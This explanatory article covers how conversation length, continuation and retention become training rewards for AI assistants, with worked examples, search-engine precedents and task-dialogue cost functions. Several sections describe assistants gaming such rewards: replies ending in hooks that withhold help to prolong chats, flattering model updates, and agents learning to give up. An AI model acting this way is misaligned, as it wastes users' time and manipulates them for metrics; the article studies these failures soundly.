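# Conversation length and engagement as training signals for AI assistants

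## What is measured and how it becomes a reward

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chat program built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Developers train the model further by scoring its replies and adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Many of the scores come from people the developer pays to compare replies. For a product with millions of users, records of what those users do are a cheaper source. These records include engagement signals: how long a conversation lasts, whether the user writes again after a reply, and whether the user comes back another day.

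Makers of social chatbots, which exist for company or entertainment, have trained directly on conversation length and engagement. Makers of general assistants also track such signals. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company does not judge ChatGPT by time spent but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. Here that is the benefit to the user, which servers do not record.

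### The signals and what a log holds

A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply. A session is a run of turns without a long break, and one user may have many sessions. Server logs contain messages with timestamps, which analysts divide into sessions by deciding how long a silence has to be to end one. The usual cutoff is 30 minutes. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1995 study of web browsing, which added 1.5 standard deviations to the mean gap between actions, 9.3 minutes, to get 25.5 minutes. Later analysts rounded the figure up. Halfaker and colleagues also examined gaps in several kinds of online activity, including web searches, Wikipedia edits and video games. Gaps of about a minute or about a day tended to be common, and gaps of about an hour less so, so they recommended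 an hour as the cutoff. Their best-fitting values still ranged from 14 minutes for one video game to 335 minutes for questions on a programming site, and none of their data came from chatbots. The cutoff affects any measure of session length, because someone who tests a piece of advice for 40 minutes and then writes again has had one session under the one-hour rule but two shorter ones under the 30-minute rule.

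Conversation length is the number of turns in a session. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, who worked on the social chat app Chai, averaged it over a set of sessions *D*:

mean conversation length = (1 / |*D*|) × Σ |*C*|, summed over every session *C* in *D*, where |*C*| is the number of turns in *C*.

An average of this kind can mislead, because a few very long conversations pull it upward. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a mean of 7.5 turns for a set of ChatGPT conversations and 11.2 for a set of Gemini conversations, with a median of 3 for both. Both sets come from a collection that Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled in *ShareChat* from links users had chosen to make public, so they probably differ from ordinary traffic. Even so, the gap between mean and median shows how a new model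 can raise the mean without any change for the typical user.

Length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is different from length in turns. In the full ShareChat collection, the average assistant message had about 1,115 tokens and the average user message had 135. Claude's conversations had nearly as many turns as ChatGPT's (4.5 against 5.3), but its messages had fewer than half as many tokens. An assistant can add tokens on its own, but the conversation only gains another turn if the user writes again.

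Time spent in a conversation is harder to measure than the number of messages. A server can record when a message arrived, but not whether the person spent the next ten minutes reading or doing something else. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had to estimate usage time in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They preferred the estimate to a message count because people who speak to the assistant may ask several questions one at a time, while people who type would put them in a single message.

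The continuation signal records whether the user sent another message after a given reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, set it to 1 if the user did and 0 if not. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes Meta's engagement-trained characters, counted only messages sent within ten minutes. Because the signal applies to a single reply, it is far more convenient for training than a property of the whole session. However, it does not measure approval. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled real chat logs by hand and found that later user messages often corrected the assistant, rephrased the request or asked for something missing, while praise was rare.

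A return visit is when a user opens the product again on a later day, and retention is the share of users who do so. Developers measure retention over different periods. Irvine and colleagues define day-30 retention as the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts users of Meta's assistant as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a related measure, the weekly active user, who has sent a message in the previous seven days. Retention is slow and costly to measure, since a test of day-30 retention has to keep the same users on the same chatbot for a month. It is also hard to attribute to any one reply.

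The largest gap in the log concerns disengagement, the user's decision to stop. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, studied the equivalent problem at Microsoft, where a search page may now answer the question itself, so the user doesn't need to click. Trained judges reviewed video recordings and interaction data from search sessions. They rated 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click as successful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so the figure doesn't estimate the success rate for search in general, but it does show that leaving without clicking isn't always a failure. Some systems come close to assuming that a silent exit is a failure. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding faults in AI agents, lists an abrupt end to a session among its explicit signs of dissatisfaction and gives it full weight,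 as it does a thumbs-down. This rule needs some way to distinguish abrupt exits from contented ones, because users who got what they came for often leave without saying anything.

### One request, six conversations

From here on, the example is a person asking an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up sales by region. The table shows six of the many ways the conversation can go. In the hook conversation, most replies end with a hook, a phrase that promises something the assistant has held back so that the user will write again.

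| Conversation | What happens | Turns | Replies followed by another message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The formula works, and the user goes on to build a monthly breakdown and a chart | 8 | 7 |
| Repair | The formula fails, and the user spends the rest of the session getting it corrected | 8 | 7 |
| Hook | The formula works, and the user keeps asking for the "one more trick" that each reply promises | 8 | 7 |
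| Drift | The formula works, and the talk turns to how lonely the user feels | 8 | 7 |
| Solved | The formula works, and the user leaves | 1 | 0 |
| Abandoned | The answer is useless, and the user leaves in disgust | 1 | 0 |

Within each group the counts are identical. Anyone who read the messages in the log could tell the four long conversations apart, but the two short ones are harder to distinguish because the user wrote nothing after the only reply. Like the counts, a return visit the next day would not distinguish the conversations, because the user of the solved conversation may come back with another task and the user of the drift conversation may come back for company.

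### Four routes from the log to the model

A count of past messages cannot train a model by itself, because training needs scores for replies that no user has seen yet. A reward model fills the gap. It is a second model that learns to predict a score for a reply, and it needs labeled examples to learn from. Irvine and colleagues took the labels from the log. In a conversation of *N* turns, they treated reply *i* as engaging if at least *K* user messages followed it:

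label of reply *i* = 1 if *N* − *i* ≥ *K*, and 0 otherwise.

With *K* = 1, each of the long spreadsheet conversations yields seven replies labeled 1 and a final reply labeled 0. The solved and the abandoned conversation each yield a single 0, so a correct formula that solves the problem gets the same label as a useless one. The reward model is trained on the text of each reply as well as its label, so it could in principle distinguish a hook from a helpful extension, but nothing in the labels trains it to do so. It learns which features of a reply tend to precede another message, whatever the reason for that message.

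Once a reward model exists, a developer can use it in reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes replies, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the well-rewarded ones. The reward usually has several parts. In the simplest form it is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁ × helpfulness + *w*₂ × safety + *w*₃ × engagement.

The last part is an engagement term, and *w*₃ sets how much helpfulness or safety the training trades for engagement. The idea predates today's assistants. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) considered conversation length among several candidate rewards for a chatbot, and found that this reward was no higher for replies that users had upvoted.

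Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a reward model for user reactions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of summing all three for every reply. They named continued conversation and a return the next day as signals that a developer might use, but chose heart emojis, in part because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of a user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A developer can thus favor return visits without rewarding them directly. At the highest weight, hearts became 28% more frequent in a live test, while helpfulness scores fell. Users often left a heart as they closed a conversation, and optimizing too strongly for hearts produced a model that repeated closing lines such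 as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Best-of-*N* selection uses the reward model without changing the assistant. The system draws *N* candidate replies to the same message, scores each one and shows the user the highest-scoring reply. Irvine and colleagues usually drew four candidates, and Pang and colleagues drew twenty. Selection pressure grows slowly with *N*. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9. Switching the selection off restores the old behavior, unless the developer has also trained the assistant on the winning replies. Nie and colleagues did this, with the predicted chance of continuation as one of the scores in the ranking.

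The last way to use these measurements is to choose between finished models. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get different versions of a product, and the developer compares what they do. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of the traffic and compared the two over a week on "breadth", the average share of periods in which a user was active, and "depth", the amount of activity among users who were active at all. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's A/B tests as covering thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

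Choosing which version to release by conversation length can change an assistant's habits even when the training reward contains no engagement term. Suppose a developer trains four versions of the spreadsheet assistant and rewards only correct formulas. The versions will still differ by chance in other habits, such as how often they close with a question. If closing questions bring more messages and the developer releases the version with the longest conversations, that version will on average ask more of them. The size of the effect can be calculated in the same way as for best-of-*N*. If the traits follow a bell curve across versions, the longest conversation length of the four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and a habit that has a correlation of 0.5 with length shifts by about half of its own standard deviation. The next round of training starts from the released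 version, so the shifts add up as long as new versions keep varying.

A/B tests can shape a model in ways that inspecting its reward function would not reveal. Nie and colleagues chose their reinforcement-learning algorithm partly by A/B test, because one candidate raised breadth by 1.52% over the other. A/B testing is coarser than reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with 128 examples in each, while an A/B test between two versions yields one decision and can only choose among habits the versions already have. But the A/B test comes last and can override other evidence. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had done well with test users, despite the doubts of some expert testers, and withdrew it within days for flattery.

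### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As long as nobody optimizes for conversation length, long conversations may well go together with satisfied users, because interesting replies are a common cause of long conversations. But optimizing for length favors everything that makes conversations longer equally, including errors and hooks.

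Engagement training uses the reward model's score as a proxy for engagement, and engagement as a proxy for benefit to the user. Either proxy can fail. In one of Meta's releases, the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The A/B test exposed that failure because it measured engagement directly, but it would count a rise in engagement as a success even if users didn't benefit. For example, a model that turned every solved spreadsheet conversation into a hook conversation would lengthen those conversations from one turn to eight.

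## Why a long conversation can mean success or failure

The four long spreadsheet conversations each ran to eight turns for a different reason: a larger task, errors by the assistant, hooks, and a lonely user's wish for company, which can grow into attachment. Curiosity about something in an answer can also prolong a conversation. Large tasks and curiosity usually bring the user some benefit. Errors and hooks waste the user's time, and attachment can comfort or harm. The turn count does not show which of these causes were present, and several can act in the same conversation.

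Suppose, for simplicity, that one main cause accounts for the length of each conversation. The average value of conversations with ℓ turns is then

average value at length ℓ = Σ *P*(*c* | ℓ) × *V*(*c*, ℓ), summed over every cause *c*,

where *P*(*c* | ℓ) is the share of ℓ-turn conversations that cause *c* produced, and *V*(*c*, ℓ) is what those conversations were worth to their users on average. Turn counts show how many conversations had ℓ turns, but not what produced them or what they were worth. Two products could therefore have identical distributions of length even though long conversations are the best ones in one product and the worst ones in the other.

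In research on emotional conversations, long chats have accompanied both good support and reported psychological harm. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support in which a language model plays the user, the simulated users talked longer with better assistants and mostly quit early when the support was poor. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Their conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after messages that expressed romantic interest. Length was hardly a sign of success in these conversations, though it is unclear from the logs whether attachment prolonged them or resulted from them.

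### The same assistant with the opposite sign

The relationship between length and value can reverse even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose people use an assistant for lookups, such as finding the right spreadsheet function, and for drafts, such as a report on regional sales. The assistant succeeds at 80% of each. The table gives invented lengths and values, and shows how many conversations per hundred are of each kind under two mixes of tasks.

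| Conversation | Turns | Value to the user | Count with 90 lookups, 10 drafts | Count with 10 lookups, 90 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved lookup | 2 | +1 | 72 | 8 |
| Failed lookup | 8 | −1 | 18 | 2 |
| Finished draft | 10 | +3 | 8 | 72 |
| Abandoned draft | 3 | −1 | 2 | 18 |

When lookups dominate, the short conversations (two or three turns) are 72 solved lookups and 2 abandoned drafts, with an average value of (72 − 2) / 74 = 0.95. The long ones (eight or ten turns) are 18 failed lookups and 8 finished drafts, and they average (−18 + 24) / 26 = 0.23. A developer with this log would conclude that short conversations are better. When drafts dominate, the short conversations average (8 − 18) / 26 = −0.38 and the long ones average (−2 + 216) / 74 = 2.89, so the developer would conclude that long conversations are better. With these numbers, short conversations have the higher average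 only when lookups make up more than about 82% of all conversations.

Designers of task-oriented dialogue systems can learn from user ratings how much each turn should raise or lower a conversation's score. But a weight learned mostly from lookups would have the wrong sign for conversations that are mostly about drafts. Knowing the task would resolve this example, because longer conversations in it are always worse for lookups and better for drafts. It would not resolve every case, because hooks that keep the user talking can make a solved lookup as long as a failed one.

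### Correlation and optimization

Suppose the developer has the log in which drafts dominate and decides to reward length. Long conversations in that log are more valuable, but whether making conversations longer adds value depends on how the assistant does it. Each of the three changes below adds about half a turn to the average conversation.

| Change to the assistant | Average turns | Average value |
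|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 2.04 |
| It rescues 7 of the 18 abandoned drafts | 8.55 | 2.32 |
| It uses hooks to add six turns to each of the 8 solved lookups | 8.54 | 2.04 at best |
| It fails the 8 lookups it used to solve | 8.54 | 1.88 |

All three earn practically the same reward for length, although rescuing a draft helps the user and failing at a lookup harms them. Training will tend to produce whichever change is easiest to learn, and ending with a teasing sentence is probably easier to learn than rescuing a draft.

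Checking the correlation again after training would not reveal the problem. Once the assistant fails every lookup, short conversations average −1.00 and long ones 2.51. The gap between them has grown from 3.28 to 3.51, even though the average conversation is worth less than before. The correlation compares conversations that differ in many ways, such as the user's task, so it doesn't measure what would happen if the same user with the same task had a longer conversation. The same problem can arise with watch time on a video platform.

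### The Bing ranking bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more relevant compared with the poor results. Bing's executives measured progress by its share of all search queries and by revenue, so the broken version looked like a success on both measures.

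Bing had assigned users at random, so the bug almost certainly caused the increases, but neither number measured whether the extra queries helped anyone.

Kohavi and colleagues untangled the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session.

In an A/B test the experimenter fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and distinct queries per session can change. Bing's analysts wanted sessions per user to rise, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. Distinct queries per session is harder to interpret, because an increase may mean that people need more attempts to complete a task, while a decrease may mean that they are giving up. The recommendation was to minimize this number on condition that users complete their tasks, which requires a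 separate measure of success. The same caution applied to advertising for the search engine itself, because a company that pays most for the ads that start the longest sessions may be paying to send people to mediocre result pages.

The same formula applies to an assistant if turns replace queries. A 10% rise in messages could come from more users, more sessions per user or more turns per session, and it is unknown whether more turns per session are good or bad. The prediction in the Bing account that the affected users would eventually have moved to a competitor is based on an analogy with a shop that raises its prices, not on measurement.

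### Good abandonment

Very short sessions are just as ambiguous. Search engineers traditionally treated a query as a failure if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called it "good abandonment" when the results page itself met the user's need, for example by showing the weather or an exchange rate. They sampled 3,600 queries from Google's logs in the United States, China and Japan that were not followed by a click or another query within 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one.

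The judges decided that a perfect results page could clearly or possibly have answered 54.8% of the abandoned American phone queries, 49.8% of the Chinese and 32.3% of the Japanese. On PCs the figures were 31.8%, 23.3% and 19.0%. These are upper bounds, because the judges had to guess what each user wanted and imagine a perfect page. When they looked at Google's real results, they found that roughly 8 to 15% of the abandoned queries in each sample were answerable but unanswered. By subtraction, Google had clearly or possibly answered around 40% or more of the American phone queries, but perhaps as few as 4% of the Japanese PC queries.

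The difference between phones and PCs resembles the change in task mix in the worked example. Li and colleagues attributed it to simpler questions on phones, not to better results. A developer who compared abandonment rates on the two devices could therefore infer a difference in quality when people were just asking different questions.

Exits are even easier to miscount with assistants. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) analyzed logs from Adobe Express, a design tool with a built-in assistant. When people made a design in the chat and then left to export it, the export landed in a new session, so the logs recorded them as having abandoned the conversation even though they had kept the result. The measured abandonment rate for chat, 59.5%, is therefore too high by an unknown amount. The share of chat activity that ended in a "meaningful action" also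 ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions qualified.

### Struggling and exploring

People who search for a long time may be learning about a subject or failing to find something specific. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) took 3,000 sessions from Bing's logs, each with at least three different but related queries. Paid judges used the queries, clicks and times to label 40% of the sessions as exploring, 23% as exploring with some struggle and 36% as struggling. They rated more than 75% of the exploring sessions as successful, but fewer than half of the struggling ones.

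Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 distinct queries and struggling ones 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. In this sample, the number of queries didn't help distinguish searchers who were doing well from those in trouble. The sample contained only long sessions, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between short and long ones.

Other features were more informative. Struggling searchers stayed close to the wording of their first query, while exploring searchers moved away from it and spent longer on the pages they opened. In the spreadsheet example, the user in the repair conversation would keep asking for the same sum, while the user in the extension conversation would move on to months and charts. A classifier that used the whole session, including its topic and how other people had behaved after the same queries, identified the type correctly 82% of the time,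 compared with 64% for always guessing "exploring". Using the first query alone, it was right 74% of the time, partly because people struggle more with some topics, such as software, than with others, such as travel.

Even a correct label of a session as struggling or exploring doesn't show whether it succeeded, since people who struggle sometimes find what they want on the last try. Hassan and colleagues also trained a model to predict success from the sequence of queries and clicks. Its accuracy was 70.8%, and rose to 76.8% when the model received the judges' labels of struggling and exploring. The judges were not the searchers, so some of their labels may be wrong.

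The meaning of a reworded request also varies between products. In Adobe Express, the rate of reworded or revised requests was 44.4% in chat and 33.1% in searches of the template gallery. Liang and colleagues attribute the rewording in the gallery to irrelevant results, and most of the rewording in chat to people adjusting a design they had just received, for instance by asking for a bluer color. The assistant searched the templates for only 0.31% of prompts, which supports this interpretation, although nobody labeled the individual messages.

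### What follow-up messages reveal

A user's next message might show whether a conversation is going well, which the turn count alone does not. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with language models about tasks of their own choosing and privately note their thoughts along the way. Of all user messages, 57.0% extended or deepened an earlier task and only 2.9% retried or revised it, so by these figures another message usually means progress.

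Liu and colleagues' results were much more negative. In the chats they labeled by hand, more than half of user messages in the later turns contained feedback on the assistant's reply, most of it negative. The two studies differ in their samples and also in their definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, because the original plot fell short. Under the *ThoughtTrace* scheme, the same message could count as an extension of the task.

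The private notes show why the distinction is hard to draw. One person preparing for a trip received a standard checklist and found it generic, but in their next message they just asked for a structured breakdown, without mentioning the disappointment. Jin and colleagues also paid their participants and gave them ten minutes per task, so participants had different reasons to continue or stop than ordinary users do.

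*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of length and mood. It used a language model to rate the tone of messages that 372 Google developers had sent to an internal coding assistant. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, positive ones about 6 and neutral ones about 4. Longer conversations offer more chances to express any feeling, which may partly explain why the neutral ones were shortest, but not why the negative ones were longer than the positive ones. The negative ones were probably longer because fixing problems took many turns. Only about 7% of user messages were negative and 1% positive. About 75% were neutral, and the rest opened a conversation, so they had no reply to react to.

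A neutral message may still come from a dissatisfied user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that disappointed them. It tested how well various models could identify the user messages that came directly after such a reply, which were about 17.8% of the total. The best methods scored about 33% on the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. Some of the disappointed users' messages contained very little evidence of disappointment. After the assistant wrote an Instagram biography for a watch shop, one user replied only "SHORTER". The dataset is too small for precise estimates, but detection was clearly far from reliable.

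Many users give no sign that a conversation has failed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to annotate 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of the conversations as failures, and in 79% of these the user had not overtly signaled a problem. Much of this silence was unavoidable, because 63% of all the conversations had only one turn, which left no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of silent failures was 50%. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. Satisfied users also leave this way, so some of these labels may be cases of good abandonment. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the one-turn prompts. Failures fell from 41.7% to under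 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still silent.

When users explain what went wrong, their explanation can help a model fix its reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The automatic judge that decided whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human annotators on these cases, but it agreed well with them in a parallel experiment with deliberately planted errors, where simulated feedback also helped both models. The continuation signal discards what the user said, because it records both "You left out the western region" and "Great, now add a chart" as a 1.

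Even praise needs interpretation, because Liu and colleagues found that when users praised an assistant, it had often gone along with an improper request.

### Whether more data would help

Collecting more conversations doesn't resolve the ambiguity of length, because a larger sample reduces only random variation. The margin of error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users make it ten times smaller, though Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer did not narrow the margin for several of Bing's key metrics. A million conversations dominated by lookups would still give long conversations an average value of 0.23, and a million dominated by drafts would still give them 2.89. Neither figure estimates what happens when an assistant makes conversations longer. Bing already had enough users to detect the effect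 of its bug, and more users would only have made its estimate of a misleading increase more precise.

The objection is stronger if "more data" means more kinds of data. The text of the messages, the type of task and a check on whether the formula worked can separate causes that a turn count combines, as the search classifier did with queries and clicks. A developer could also ask a random sample of users how valuable their conversations were, and use the answers to estimate how value varies with length for that product. These estimates help interpret existing logs, but they apply only to the assistant and users that produced those logs. If the developer then trains on length, the mix of causes changes. Hooks that were rare in the old logs may become common in the new ones, and the old estimates will then overstate the value of the extra turns. The developer would need to survey users again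 after each round of training.

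## Turn count as a cost in task-oriented dialogue

Task-oriented dialogue systems help people with a definite task, such as finding a train or checking email by phone. Users want the result, so designers usually penalize every turn, whereas makers of social chatbots have counted long conversations as a success. Since the 1990s, some researchers have used surveys to estimate the size of this penalty from users' ratings, while others fix it in advance.

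### Estimating the cost with PARADISE

The best-known method for estimating the cost is PARADISE, which Walker, Litman and colleagues developed at AT&T Labs (*PARADISE*, 1997) to compare systems that succeed more often with systems that finish sooner. Their main example was a pair of Italian train-timetable systems. One asked callers to confirm what it had heard ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while the other included its guess in the next question. The confirming system succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and it was unclear which difference mattered more.

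PARADISE first describes the task as a list of facts that the caller and the system have to exchange. For the timetable, these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. After each test conversation, the researchers compare the facts exchanged with an answer key and enter the results in a confusion matrix, a table with the correct values in its columns and the values from the conversation in its rows. Entries on the diagonal are correct, and the others are misunderstandings that remained at the end. Misunderstandings that the caller cleared up count as costs instead.

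Task success is the kappa coefficient of this table:

κ = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) / (1 − *P*(E)),

where *P*(A) is the share of facts that match the key and *P*(E) is the share that would match by chance. The researchers estimate *P*(E) by squaring the share of the key that each value makes up and adding the squares. The correction for chance makes it possible to compare different tasks, since a system that has to pick one of two values will guess right more often than one that has to pick among fifty. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented results for 100 conversations per system. *P*(E) was 0.079 for both. The confirming system had *P*(A) = 0.795 and so κ = 0.777, and the faster one had *P*(A) = 0.59 and κ = 0.555.

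The costs can be anything that designers want to minimize, such as elapsed time, the number of utterances or the number of utterances spent on repairs. Because these have different units, PARADISE converts each measure to a *z*-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations:

*N*(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*) / (standard deviation of *x*).

In the invented data, conversations averaged 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a conversation of 23 utterances has a *z*-score of −0.83. The performance of a conversation is then

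Performance = α × *N*(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × *N*(*c*ᵢ), summed over every cost *c*ᵢ.

Each user fills in a satisfaction survey after the conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights α and *w*ᵢ that best predict the survey scores. The researchers then drop the factors that aren't statistically significant and fit the rest again. The weight on turns is therefore an estimate and can be near zero.

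This happened in the invented example, which had 16 users. The fitted function was

Performance = 0.40 × *N*(κ) − 0.78 × *N*(repair utterances),

and the total number of utterances dropped out. Users had given the long conversations low ratings, but length had a correlation of 0.91 with repairs, so it added almost nothing once the regression had taken repairs into account. A missing weight on turns therefore doesn't show that users are indifferent to length. The faster system came out ahead, at 0.44 against −0.44, despite its lower κ, although the difference fell just short of significance.

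Once the weights are known, a developer can predict satisfaction without asking users again. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a function to other systems or tasks before testing which factors generalize.

### What the early studies found

The first real test used ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. Walker, Hindle and colleagues, in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997), had twelve people complete three tasks each. Half of them used a version that asked a series of narrow questions, and the other half used a version that let them make a whole request in one sentence. The question-by-question version needed more user turns (21.9 against 15.3), but it understood callers better, with a mean recognition score of 0.90 against 0.72. The regression gave

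Performance = 0.63 × *N*(mean recognition score) − 0.32 × *N*(user turns).

Turns counted against the system, but with about half the weight of recognition, so the longer version scored higher (0.21 against −0.21). This ranking is tentative because the survey scores themselves did not differ significantly between the versions. Task success had no weight because callers completed the task in 33 of the 36 conversations, which left very little variation for the regression to use. A PARADISE weight reflects how much a factor varied in the sample as well as how much users care about it, so task success could have no weight even though callers surely cared whether they got their messages.

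Length mattered even less in the next studies. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), Walker, Litman and colleagues analyzed a larger set of ELVIS conversations together with conversations from TOOT, a phone system for American train schedules. For ELVIS, elapsed time was a significant predictor of satisfaction, but the number of turns was not. For TOOT, no measure of efficiency was significant. The significant predictors were whether callers thought they had completed the task, how well the system recognized their speech and how often they interrupted it. Walker and colleagues suggested that people are poor judges of elapsed time but notice when a system misunderstands them or asks them to repeat themselves, though they had not yet tested this explanation.

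A PARADISE function can also serve as a reward for training. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) let ELVIS choose at random among several ways of asking questions, summarizing folders and reading messages in 219 conversations with 73 people. She fitted a function to their ratings and used its value as the reward at the end of each conversation. The regression dropped elapsed time, user turns and system turns, and kept perceived task completion, recognition, the rate of interruptions and the share of utterances that ELVIS had rejected as unclear. The share of rejected utterances had a small positive weight, even though each rejection adds a turn for the caller. Asking again may have annoyed callers less than acting on a mistake would have.

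The trained version used narrow questions and read the first matching message without being asked. With six new callers, it averaged 25.8 user turns, compared with 20.0 during training, and satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40. The test had only 18 conversations and the improvement was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), so it isn't strong evidence that this version was better or that callers enjoyed the extra turns. Still, the test shows that a system trained on estimated satisfaction can end up with longer conversations even when the task stays the same.

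### A fixed price per turn

In later work on reinforcement learning for dialogue, researchers often skipped the survey and chose the reward themselves. A typical choice is 20 points for completing the task and −1 for every turn. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and takes *T* turns on average, its average reward is

20 × *p* − *T*.

This is much easier to use than PARADISE, because reinforcement learning can require thousands of conversations and few people would fill in that many surveys. The penalty per turn also stops an agent from endlessly repeating the same question because it might eventually succeed. But it treats one success as worth 20 turns, a ratio no user has confirmed. The table uses four invented agents to show how much depends on that ratio.

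| Agent | Chance of success | Turns | Reward with 20 points for success | Reward with 40 points for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Quick | 75% | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| Gives up | 0% | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Persists | 40% | 12 | −4 | 4 |

When success is worth 20 points, the quick agent scores higher than the careful one (8 against 6), although it fails a quarter of its users. Each turn subtracts one point, so an extra turn raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The careful agent takes five more turns, so its success rate would have to be 25 percentage points higher to match the quick agent's score, but it is only 15 percentage points higher. The careful agent scores higher once a success is worth more than about 33 points.

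The other two agents face a difficult request. Giving up at turn 2 scores −2, while continuing to turn 12 with a 40% chance of success scores 8 − 12 = −4 on average. Training therefore favors giving up whenever ten more turns offer less than a 50% chance of success. Giving up may be good for the user if the agent hands the call to a human, but not if the user has no other way to get the task done. A developer can discourage giving up by adding a penalty for failure. With a penalty of 10 points, giving up scores −12 and continuing scores 8 − 6 − 12 = −10 on average, so the agent keeps trying.

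The choice of reward can matter in practice. In Walker's training data for ELVIS, conversations with narrow questions had a completion rate of 87% and averaged 21.5 user turns, so their fixed reward would have been 17.4 − 21.5 = −4.1. Conversations in which callers could make whole requests had a completion rate of 80% and averaged 17.0 turns, for a reward of −1.0. The fixed reward would have favored the second style, although callers were less satisfied with it (scores of 25.0 against 28.9).

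The fixed reward does better than a continuation signal on some of the six spreadsheet conversations. The solved conversation earns 19 points and the abandoned one −1, whereas the continuation signal gave their replies the same label. The hook and drift conversations earn 12, so training would discourage an assistant from prolonging a solved problem. However, the extension conversation also earns 12, even though that user got a monthly breakdown and a chart as well as the formula. If the developer counts these as three completed tasks, the conversation's reward rises to 52. To assign the reward, someone has to know what the user wanted and whether the help worked, which is easy in a laboratory or with a simulated user but not from a server log.

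### Where a turn cost misleads

A confirming question adds a turn but may prevent a serious error later. Suppose a timetable system mishears one request in ten, and one extra question would catch every error. The question gains an average of 2 points (10% of the 20 for success) and loses 1 for the extra turn, so the agent learns to ask it. If better speech recognition cuts the error rate to one in fifty, the question gains only 0.4 points and the agent learns to leave it out. Leaving it out is reasonable for a timetable, where the caller can ask again, but not for a system that buys tickets. The fixed reward gives zero points both for buying no ticket and for buying the wrong one, even though the wrong ticket leaves the caller worse off.

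PARADISE has a similar problem. Walker, Litman and colleagues counted ten repair utterances in the sample conversation with the timetable system that confirms what callers say. Two of them were a question and answer confirming that the caller wanted to go to Milan, which the system had heard correctly the first time.

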